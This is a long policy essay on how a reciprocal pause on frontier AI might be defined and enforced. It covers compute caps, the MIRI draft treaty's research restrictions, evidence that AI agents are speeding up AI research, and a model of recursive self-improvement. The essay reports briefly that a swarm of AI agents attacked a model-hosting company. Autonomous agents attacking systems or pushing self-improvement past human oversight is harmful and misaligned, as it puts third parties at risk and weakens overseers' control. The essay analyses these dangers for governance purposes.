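A cap on computation might slow research as well as training, because experiments also need chips. To find out how much, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. For each one, he added up the computation for all the models the researchers trained for the paper that introduced it. He also noted the combined speed of their chips where the paper gave enough detail.

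| Innovation | What it does | Total FLOP | Speed of the chips, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | The basic design of today's language models | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 0.1 |
| ZeRO (2019) | Divides a model's weights, and the values needed to update them, among many chips | Negligible | 50 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Does the same calculation with less movement of data | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Balance the size of a model against the amount of text | 1.1 × 10²³ | Unknown |
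| Multi-head latent attention (2024) | Compresses what the model keeps in memory | 1.6 × 10²³ | Unknown |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains the model to guess several tokens ahead | 3.9 × 10²³ | Unknown |

Nine of the 36 took almost no computation. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers could check the results without training a whole model, though they did need many chips for a short time. One method for spreading training over large clusters used the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

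Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under various caps on computing power. Capping total operations at the number used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would limiting researchers to 8 H100s. He concluded that caps alone "are unlikely to dramatically slow AI algorithmic progress". He added that American chip export controls were also unlikely to slow a rival's research, because the rival probably already has enough chips.

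These caps are much stricter than the limits in the MIRI draft. Barnett has in mind a budget for everything a researcher does, such as 10²¹ FLOP a month, while the draft limits each training run separately. For each of 24 of the 36 innovations on his list, the experiments took less than 10²² FLOP in total, the level at which the draft starts to require approval for a single run. The experiments for each of the 36 took less than 10²⁴. The draft's limits would therefore have allowed researchers to develop every innovation on the list, although some would have needed approval.

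The estimate that half would survive is probably too high for a pause that began now, because older innovations took less compute. Eight of the 36 date from 2024, and seven of those took more than 6 × 10²² FLOP. Among innovations that used a measurable amount of compute, total compute grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued until 2028, the median innovation would take about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks caps at that level might slow research. The hardware figures are also skewed toward innovations that took less compute, because only 23 innovations have one, and ten of the twelve that took more than 10²² FLOP do not.

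Published papers rarely report failed experiments or the later tests that confirm a method at scale, so the research used more compute than the papers show. But researchers with plenty of chips had little reason to save compute, and under a cap they would run smaller tests and give up on bad ideas sooner. They could also run their chips for longer. Eight H100s at full speed would take about five months to perform 10²³ operations, so a limit on hardware would delay such work without preventing it.

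The count also gives all 36 innovations equal weight, though a few mattered far more than the rest. Whether a cap would slow progress depends mostly on those few.

### Do the important advances need large runs?

Gundlach and colleagues, mostly at MIT, think that large runs matter a great deal. They started from the estimate by Ho and colleagues, which implies that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to trace the gain to its sources. In experiments with models of up to 29 million weights, they removed one modern component at a time and measured the loss in efficiency. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. All the tested components together accounted for a factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for better data, better tokenizers and other methods they had not tested brought the total to about 76, which leaves a factor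 of nearly 300 unexplained.

Their explanation is that the most valuable advances help more at larger scale. Before 2017 the usual language model was an LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. In their experiments, a transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than an LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the scale of 2023 models, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers gave a 352-fold gain in efficiency. The Chinchilla scaling laws contributed a further factor of 3.7, and the advances that work equally well at all scales contributed 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold. Measured in doublings, the two advances that depend on scale account for 88% of the total.

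They conclude that limits on computing power, including regulatory ones, "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress". Some ideas might even look harmful in small models, so researchers under a compute cap would discard them. Sanderson and colleagues found two possible examples in their own tests, multi-query attention and sparse attention. Both simplify the part of a transformer that relates tokens to each other. A figure below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

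| Change | Gain in a model with 50 million weights | Gain in a model with 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embedding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues read the top three rows as evidence that some advances help at every scale, so research could continue under hardware limits. But the combined gain almost halved when the model doubled in size. The tests cover only two small models, neither fully trained, and don't show how much of the gain would remain in a model a thousand times larger.

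The history of the transformer weakens the case that large runs are needed for discovery. Its inventors used one machine with eight chips and about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the design was clearly better even at that scale. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that it matched earlier translation systems with 20 to 50 times less computation. Large runs later made the transformer far more valuable, but a similar discovery under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would be useful almost at once, because the cap is well above the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP that Gundlach and colleagues take as the scale of 2023.

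A cap at that level would therefore mainly block ideas that outperform existing methods only above it, and nobody knows how many of those there are. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate from very small models and leave a 6.5-fold gap unexplained, so their split between the two kinds of advance is approximate. Their results and Barnett's are compatible if progress under a cap consists of many small gains from small experiments and an occasional large jump from a new design. The average rate of progress would probably fall, but the parties could not use that average to predict reliably how long a cap would last.

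Scale also affects fairness between rivals, because in the past the companies with the largest runs gained the most from new methods. An equal cap on each run would remove that advantage, though a rival with more chips could still run more experiments at once.

### Article VIII of the MIRI draft

Barnett's 2025 study ends by suggesting that governments would have to combine caps with other measures, such as laws. Article VIII of the MIRI draft is the most detailed attempt at one. It restricts research that would "materially advance toward" artificial superintelligence (ASI) or make the treaty harder to verify, and lists four kinds:

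- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would make models significantly more capable or dramatically cut the computation they need
- methods for training a model across many separate sites, or for getting around the limits on computation
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A division of the treaty's technical body then classifies each restricted activity as controlled or banned. Governments must monitor controlled research and let the division review it. They must prevent banned research, and may not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it, or help another country do it. The article doesn't list which activities belong in each class, so that is left to the division, which also answers researchers' questions and can reclassify activities as conditions change.

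Research on particular applications stays legal if it doesn't advance general abilities. The draft encourages such work in medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robotics. Each country sets up an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, penalizes violations and provides a secure place to report accidental restricted discoveries. Countries check on each other partly by interviewing researchers and embedding auditors in high-risk organizations.

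Under Article IV's list of approved methods, a team that found a better method on an unmonitored cluster could not legally use it in a run above 10²² FLOP. This may be the more practical of the two rules, because inspectors already have access to the code of a monitored run, whereas a banned experiment on a few chips could take place almost anywhere. AI agents may also soon run many such experiments without much human help.

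Scher and colleagues call research restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea", and give three reasons for proposing them anyway.

If algorithmic efficiency keeps improving threefold a year, the smallest cluster that inspectors must watch shrinks by the same factor each year, until the treaty has to cover consumer computers.

**Sudden jumps.** By one estimate, the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a factor of 77 at 2017 scale, or about four years of progress. Governments have time to adjust their limits when progress is steady, but a sudden jump may leave them almost none.

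**Other approaches to AI.** Someone might find a way to build powerful AI with different methods and far fewer chips. A treaty based on counting FLOP would then do little to restrict it.

The argument from jumps is the strongest for a long pause. Lowering the cap on a schedule could deal with steady progress for a few years, though with a growing burden on everyone with a small cluster, but it can't deal with an unforeseen discovery. The argument from other approaches is more speculative and harder to act on because, as Scher and colleagues concede, a few people with ordinary hardware might be enough to develop one.

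The case for restricting research is weaker for a short pause. If methods improve threefold a year, they improve by a factor of 1.7 in six months, which matters less than the uncertainty about where a dangerous level begins. According to Barnett's 2026 paper, governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold back AI for more than a few months. At the higher catch-up rates, methods improve four- to eightfold in six months, so even a six-month pause might need restrictions.

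### Scientific freedom and two precedents

The ban would cover teaching and publishing as well as experiments, so a professor could break the law by giving a lecture. It would also affect people with no interest in building superintelligence, since a cheaper way to train a general-purpose model is useful to universities and small companies. Scher and colleagues reply that they are describing what a halt would require, whether or not people like it. They want the rules to be as narrow as possible within AI and to have almost no effect outside it, and they cite earlier cases in which governments or scientists restricted dangerous research.

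The main government precedent is nuclear secrecy. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private researcher, produced it, unless the government chose to release it. Officials have decided which information is secret and which is public ever since, much as the Research Controls division would under Article VIII.

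The precedent has serious limits. The American government kept weapons information secret while continuing to work on weapons, so the law is evidence that a state can keep knowledge from others, but not that two rivals can both stop looking for it. No court has settled whether the rule violates the constitutional protection of free speech. The best chance to settle it came in 1979, when the government sued to stop *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. Also, anyone with a few chips can use a better training method, whereas a bomb design is of little use without uranium or plutonium.

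Encryption is a closer comparison because it is also mathematics that runs on ordinary computers. The American government used its arms-export rules to hold back private work on encryption until 1996, and has placed secrecy orders on hundreds of related patents. Scher and colleagues cite these rules as a model. The rules show that a government can restrict software and mathematics for decades, but a single country imposed them for its own advantage and gave up much of its control once encryption became important to business.

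Scientists have also restricted their own research. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The guidelines ruled out some especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. This is good evidence that researchers will accept limits when they believe in the danger. But most of the field could continue with precautions, and the forbidden experiments were easy to name. Article VIII would forbid the main line of work in a field with far more money at stake, and many AI researchers don't share MIRI's view of the danger.

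### Where to draw the line

Article VIII restricts methods that would "dramatically" reduce the computation needed, which leaves a great deal to judgment. Gundlach and colleagues found that most individual changes reduce it by less than a factor of 2, so a hundred researchers could each make a small, permitted improvement and together produce a large one. The commentary by Scher and colleagues would close this gap by covering all research that might make AI more efficient to train, but that would include a large part of computer science, including faster ways of doing the same arithmetic.

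The article mentions training methods but also doesn't specify whether a better dataset counts as one. If Epoch AI is right that most progress may come from better data, a ban on new algorithms would miss most of that progress unless it also covered how companies choose and clean their text.

The exemption for applications would be the hardest part to apply. "Attention Is All You Need" tested the transformer on translating English into German and French, which looks like a specific application. A regulator in 2017 could reasonably have approved the work and learned only later that the same design advanced almost every other use of AI. One possible test is whether a method still works in an unrelated field, but to find out, the regulator would have to run that experiment or let someone else run it.

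Supporters can reply that most laws are unclear in some cases, which regulators settle individually. The division could answer a researcher's question before the work begins, and put doubtful projects in the controlled class, where they could continue under supervision. This works if the two governments trust the division and it decides quickly. An informal reciprocal pause would have no such body, so each government would interpret the ban for its own researchers and would have a strong incentive to call useful work an application.

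### Safety research and the end of the pause

A ban could also stop some of the research that a pause is meant to allow. Many safety methods are new ways of training general-purpose models. Constitutional AI, for example, trains a model to follow a written list of principles. Gundlach and colleagues include it among methods that make models more useful without making pretraining more efficient. Under Article VIII, an improved version might count as a restricted method if it also made the model more capable. It would also not be on the approved list for monitored runs until the technical body added it.

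Scher and colleagues want the pause to last until alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has a several-year record of solving its problems, so the draft has to leave some room for this work. The obvious place for it is the controlled class, where researchers could test new safety methods on small models while both governments watched. But each government would learn of the other's results, and some of those results would also improve capability.

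Finally, research results could accumulate until the pause ends. If the pause stops only large training runs and leaves research unrestricted, a developer could resume after two years with methods nine times more efficient if efficiency triples each year, or 36 times more efficient if it grows sixfold each year. Its first new run could then be a much bigger jump than it would have made without the pause. A research ban would reduce this accumulation, but people will still have ideas and may save them for later. Those ideas would be worth less than tested ones, since researchers can't tell without experiments which of them work, or work together.

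Under the MIRI draft, the pause need not end all at once. Scher and colleagues suggest that one condition for lifting the restrictions could be a cautious, globally monitored project to develop AI. An informal pause would have no such transition, and either side could resume whenever it chose. A side that had secretly continued its research for three years, tripling its algorithmic efficiency each year, would then be 27 times as efficient as one that had stopped, enough to make up for having a twentieth of its rival's chips.

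## Using existing models to do AI research

A developer can do some of its research by giving a finished model a question, some chips and a set of tools, and letting it write the code, run the experiments and report the results. Running the model is inference, which the MIRI draft leaves unlimited, but the work is algorithmic research, which Article VIII restricts. Under a pause that allows inference and forbids such research, whether a developer may run a model therefore depends on what it uses the model for. The same weights on the same chips could build a web shop or test a new training method.

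The amount of computation doesn't show which of these is happening. At two operations per active weight, R1 needs about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to write a token. A thousand agents that each wrote a million tokens a day for a year would use about 2.7 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1% of V3's pretraining run. Agents also read a lot, and the leading models are probably larger than R1, so the real total could be many times higher. It would probably still be small compared with the computation a popular service uses.

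### How much of the work models can do

IFP divides the skills that AI research needs into software engineering, such as writing the code for experiments and training runs, and research taste, which means choosing the experiments worth running. There is strong evidence that AI models are good at the engineering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that in 2024 models could rerun a published paper's code and confirm its results about 20% of the time, and that fifteen months later they had practically solved that test. Claude now writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges into its systems, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has become the bottleneck.

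Research taste is harder to measure, and most of the evidence on it comes from AI companies. IFP describes a project in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers each had about five to seven days to propose and test ideas on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97% and the people by 23%. The comparison included only two people, and a problem with a numerical score suits a model that can make many attempts.

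In September Anthropic published a broader measure, an index of the share of its AI research and development (R&D) that Claude "leads". It rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index also doesn't measure speed. If the 26% would have taken people 26% of their time, and Claude did it instantly, the company would finish the same work in 74% of the time, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. Any larger speed-up would have to come partly from Claude's help with work that people lead.

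OpenAI announced the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have a model that can advance deep learning research by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

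The main independent test is less favorable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A check on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to support a general rule, and Anthropic has since released several stronger models. But the results fit the rest of the evidence, in which models are much better at carrying out a research plan than at judging whether the result is good.

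### Whether research has sped up

Anthropic's public risk report in August claimed that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible.

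The private version became known through METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. On 5 November they published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They found that the public August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

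Most of the figures below are based on a score that combines a model's results on many tests. The earlier rate covers March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Anthropic's pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, when it released Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, when it released Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, with unreleased models included | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
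| METR, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR, overall judgment | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two possible reasons for the lower figure across all developers. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have understated their ability, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than those of its rivals. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either would make the acceleration look larger than it is. IFP points out that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August. However, Epoch AI could only test released models, and Anthropic finished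 training three unreleased ones between July and October.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that the use of AI in research accounts for about 80% of it. Taken literally, this guess implies that if the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times the earlier rate without AI's help. Staff told METR that AI helps mainly by assisting human researchers, not by working on its own.

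Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removals in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make the work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster too. A rival government would face the same problem with far less access than METR had.

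These figures also come from a company that was free to train new models. A pause on pretraining would keep researchers from testing the agents' best ideas at full scale, and the agents would stop improving through new pretraining. A paused developer therefore probably could not match the doubled pace.

### The feedback loop, step by step

People who worry about automated research mostly worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build their successors. In the full version no human is involved. The argument that this could speed up without limit has four steps:

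1. Models can do a large part of AI research.
2. When they do, AI progress gets faster.
3. The progress yields models that are better at research, or cheaper to run in large numbers.
4. Each round of gains outweighs the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement.

The evidence above supports the claim that models can do much of the work, at least in engineering. Whether this speeds up progress depends on what they can't do. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that their best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, but even if the estimate were right, the company's overall gain could be much smaller. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole would take about half as long (0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.50). Code review, for example, has not kept up, and experiments still need chips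 however quickly an agent designs them.

IFP lists other possible limits. Data may run short, and gains on problems with checkable answers may not carry over to messier work. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, computation or data over the following 12 months. It isn't confident in that conclusion, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information.

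A pause would weaken the feedback loop in which AI agents do research that leads to better agents, but would not stop it. The loop would weaken most at the step where research turns into better models, because a developer that can't pretrain can't make full use of a new pretraining method. Agents could still improve the data for reinforcement learning, distil a model into one that takes less compute to run, or design a better harness. If they halve the compute each agent needs, the same chips can run twice as many agents.

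In a simple model, AI agents do all the research, and each doubling of research effort doubles the efficiency of AI software r times. The same chips can then run more agents, which adds r doublings of effort. Those add r² more, and so on. If r is below 1, the total, including the first doubling, is 1 / (1 − r) doublings. With r at 0.5, a developer that doubled its chips would end up with two doublings of research effort instead of one. If r is 1 or more, research effort grows without limit, even with no new chips.

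Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, which in this simplified model means r is below 1. METR's finding of a doubled pace is consistent with that estimate, because a loop with r at 0.5 doubles the gain from any outside push without running away. The dispute is about whether r will stay below 1. METR sees a significant risk that further progress will bring even faster acceleration, partly because it observed no strong diminishing returns. The blogger thezvi goes further in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, saying that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. IFP acknowledges that even full automation might only keep the present trend going.

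An estimate made in 2026 can go out of date as agents take over more of the research. While people still do part of the work, adding agents speeds it up less than the model assumes, but this gap shrinks as agents take over the remaining tasks. The loop could therefore move closer to sustaining itself even if ideas become no easier to find. A pause that left automated research unrestricted would be fairly safe if r stayed well below 1 and the number of chips stayed fixed, because progress would keep slowing. If r were above 1, a cap on training runs would not limit AI progress for long.

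### Moving chips to inference, or controlling inference

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed it by the next day, according to Fortune (2026), including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi stresses that the signatories want the means to slow down later and are not asking anyone to slow down now. The signatories explain that no company or country wants to slow down alone.

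The letter doesn't define pacing, but IFP tries to. Under its proposal, experts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would then encourage it to move chips and staff away from that research. The company could move them to inference and new applications, which spread the benefits of existing models, or to work on safety and on society's ability to withstand attacks.

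IFP's pacing is much milder than a pause. IFP says that paced automated research might still improve AI much faster than today. It is concerned about jumps in ability that come too quickly for anyone to respond. Claude Mythos, for example, brought a marked jump in cybersecurity skills, and IFP asks what would happen if jumps like that came every week or day. Automation could make dangers arrive sooner and also remove the people who might notice them.

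This plan treats inference as the safe use for computing power. The MIRI draft also leaves inference unrestricted, but Scher and colleagues would want governments to control it if existing models could substantially advance AI research. METR estimates that AI now accounts for most of Anthropic's acceleration, which suggests that models are closer to that point than when Scher and colleagues wrote.

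As long as agents need skilled people to direct them, a treaty can restrict research by restricting those people, and Article VIII's interviews and penalties apply to them whatever tools they use. Once agents can work without such help, a few people with enough chips could do as much research as a large laboratory. Scher and colleagues would then have to abandon the exemption that makes their treaty tolerable for everyone else.

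Both approaches require someone to distinguish research use from other uses. IFP's plan fails if a company moves its chips to "inference" and the agents running on them keep designing training methods. MIRI's plan works only while models can't do much research. After that, a government would have to either separate the uses or restrict them all.

AI research is hard to separate from ordinary programming because the tasks look alike. Making a program run faster is the same job whether the program handles payroll or trains a model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, accounts for 4.5% of all public code submissions on GitHub, the main site for sharing software, according to The Next Web. Some of its users presumably build AI, and they don't have to disclose it.

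A company can more easily distinguish AI research from other uses of its models when the use is internal, since it knows which requests come from its research staff. IFP proposes that companies voluntarily report how they divide their computing power between pretraining, reinforcement learning, research tasks such as designing experiments, and serving customers. A company under a pause would have reason to classify borderline work as serving customers.

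The hardware firm amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, gives examples of claims that technical tools might one day prove to a rival. One is that certain chips run only inference. Proving this would help enforce a cap on training runs, but it wouldn't stop research agents, which run on inference. Another is that a company's internal AI research is done by a particular model that has passed certain tests. This would restrict only which model does the research. IFP says that none of these tools is mature, and that by optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on them.

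### Amodei's evaluators and waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. He says AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI helps build its next generation, and that this process "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". His second reason is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He fears that a more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage.

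The essay proposes three steps. Outside evaluators would get the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Oversight of automated research would depend largely on the evaluators. They would see the training process as well as the finished model, so they could tell whether a company's agents were improving its next model, which outsiders could not learn by measuring computation.

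In late November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also called for a law with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Companies would have to wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that this wait covers any newly trained model that advances the frontier, that safety work is exempt, and that an agency could extend the wait under the proposed law.

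The length of the wait matters because new models come quickly. Anthropic finished its three unreleased models over roughly three months, or one every four to six weeks. A 14-day wait would delay each model's contribution by at most half of that interval. A wait of 60 to 90 days would keep the company's research agents one to three models behind its newest, which would noticeably slow the research loop. It would also give people time to study a model before relying on it.

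A waiting period does little about existing models, which could go on doing research throughout. In a pause without new pretraining, it would apply only if fine-tuned or distilled models counted as new. Like the other proposals, it also requires distinguishing between uses of a model, which is difficult because safety research may make models more capable too. However, a company would have to apply the rule to only one or two models at a time, for a few weeks each.

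Critics quoted by Common Dreams think Amodei's plan is too weak to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, instead objects that Amodei doesn't say how to keep the regulator honest, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

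His position makes a reciprocal arrangement harder. He calls even a six-week delay "very substantial", since American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and to stop it from distilling American models. If both countries froze training but left automated research unrestricted, the United States would have better research agents and more chips to run them on, so China would probably insist on limiting the research.

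## Ways to define what is paused

Two governments that agreed to pause would need to define which work stops and which continues. They could draw the line by the size of a training run, the kind of work, how capable the result is, or how much of a developer's computing power goes into development. The sample clauses below are invented, but each closely resembles part of a real proposal or something an AI company did in 2026.

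### A limit on size

> Neither party shall allow a training run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP on a new model, or of more than 10²³ FLOP on a model that existed when the pause began.

These are the MIRI draft's limits without its inspectors and exceptions. A developer can work out before it starts whether a run complies. Because the clause applies to each run separately, the developer can also split a forbidden run into several permitted ones. A cumulative version would add a sentence:

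> A training run's FLOP count includes all FLOP used, since the pause began, to train the same model, the models it descends from, and any model that generated its training data.

With this addition, the RL run that produced R1-Zero would count towards DeepSeek's final R1, although R1-Zero contributed only text.

Either version also needs a rule for runs already under way. Suppose a run planned at 10²⁶ FLOP is 60% complete when the pause starts, so it has already used sixty times the limit. If the rule forbids only starting new runs, developers that hear about the talks will hurry to start runs before the pause. If it also forbids continuing existing runs, the developer still has a saved copy of the weights, and that unfinished model may already be better than its last product. The parties would have to decide whether the developer may fine-tune and sell it.

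Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that lawmakers in the United States, the EU, the UK and China mostly assumed that AI would become more capable through larger pretraining runs, while companies were already turning to longer reasoning at run time. A size clause rests on the same assumption as the lawmakers.

### A list of activities

> Neither party shall allow anyone to pretrain a general-purpose model, apply reinforcement learning to one, or train one on another model's output. Other work may continue.

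A list like this lets the parties stop the work that worries them most, whatever its size, but it permits every method the drafters didn't think of. A developer barred from using RL could have its model write sixteen attempts at each problem, keep the correct ones and fine-tune on those. This would bring some of the same gains without being called RL. The ban on training with another model's output might not apply either, since the model would be learning from its own.

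The MIRI draft lists forbidden research in Article VIII and allows monitored runs to use only approved methods. The second rule blocks methods that Article VIII does not name, but it would also delay new safety techniques.

### A ceiling on results

> Neither party shall create an AI system that scores more than two points higher on the agreed tests than the best system either party had when the pause began. Testers may use any software and spend up to $300 on each task.

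The best-known proposal to cap the capability of new models is the 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which asked laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The letter didn't specify how to measure power. OpenAI hadn't published the size of GPT-4's training run either, so other developers could only guess whether their next model would qualify. Any ceiling on capability has this problem, because developers learn how capable a model is only after training it. In practice, a ceiling limits which models developers may keep and use, and they would have to delete or lock away any model that exceeded it.

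In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a way to measure models that might make a ceiling more precise. He proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they had better ways to monitor their models, with perplexity as one of the measures. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. Its logarithm is the average loss per token:

log-perplexity = −(1/T) × Σ ln pₜ

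Here T is the number of tokens in a test text and pₜ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) lists OpenAI's measurements, made on code from its internal codebase that the models had not trained on:

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
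|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to solve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further "transformative" abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The conversion in the last column assumes natural logarithms. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that the bottom row is an extrapolation, not the limit Pachocki wants. He has not named one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), but no other developer has agreed to it.

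Unlike a FLOP count, perplexity usefully falls when a developer finds a better training method, even if the run is no larger, so it comes close to measuring effective compute. But according to The Vanguard USA, Pachocki himself lists longer reasoning as one way to raise a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore cap pretraining even as methods improve, but it would miss most gray-zone activity.

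Developers would also need to agree on how to measure it. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which makes their perplexity per token look lower. For example, if two models both have a loss of 1.2 per word, but one uses 1.3 tokens per word and the other uses 1.6, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.75. On OpenAI's scale, that is a bigger difference than between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dividing the loss by the number of characters would remove this problem. Developers would still have to agree on which text to use, since a developer's model will usually do best on text like its own training data.

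OpenAI already applies a result definition to cyberattacks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. When Astra reached this level, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and released the model instead of halting. The case also shows how quickly tests can stop being useful. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. A ceiling based on a test like ExploitBench would stop working once the best model had a perfect score.

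Anthropic also uses capability thresholds, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that at the threshold for automated research, the company commits to pursue goals that it sets out in a published roadmap and describes as "no hard commitments". Other definitions are looser. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction, so the permitted level can rise over time. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, though no test exists for this.

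### A limit on the share of computing power

> In any quarter, no developer may use more than 20% of its computing power for development. Development means training models, testing ways to train them, and running models to do either. Serving customers is not development.

The closest actual proposal is IFP's plan to move chips and staff away from risky automated research, which does not specify a percentage and would rely on incentives. Anthropic has done something similar with staff. In spring 2026, it redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left pretraining and RL to work on safeguards (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its earlier work.

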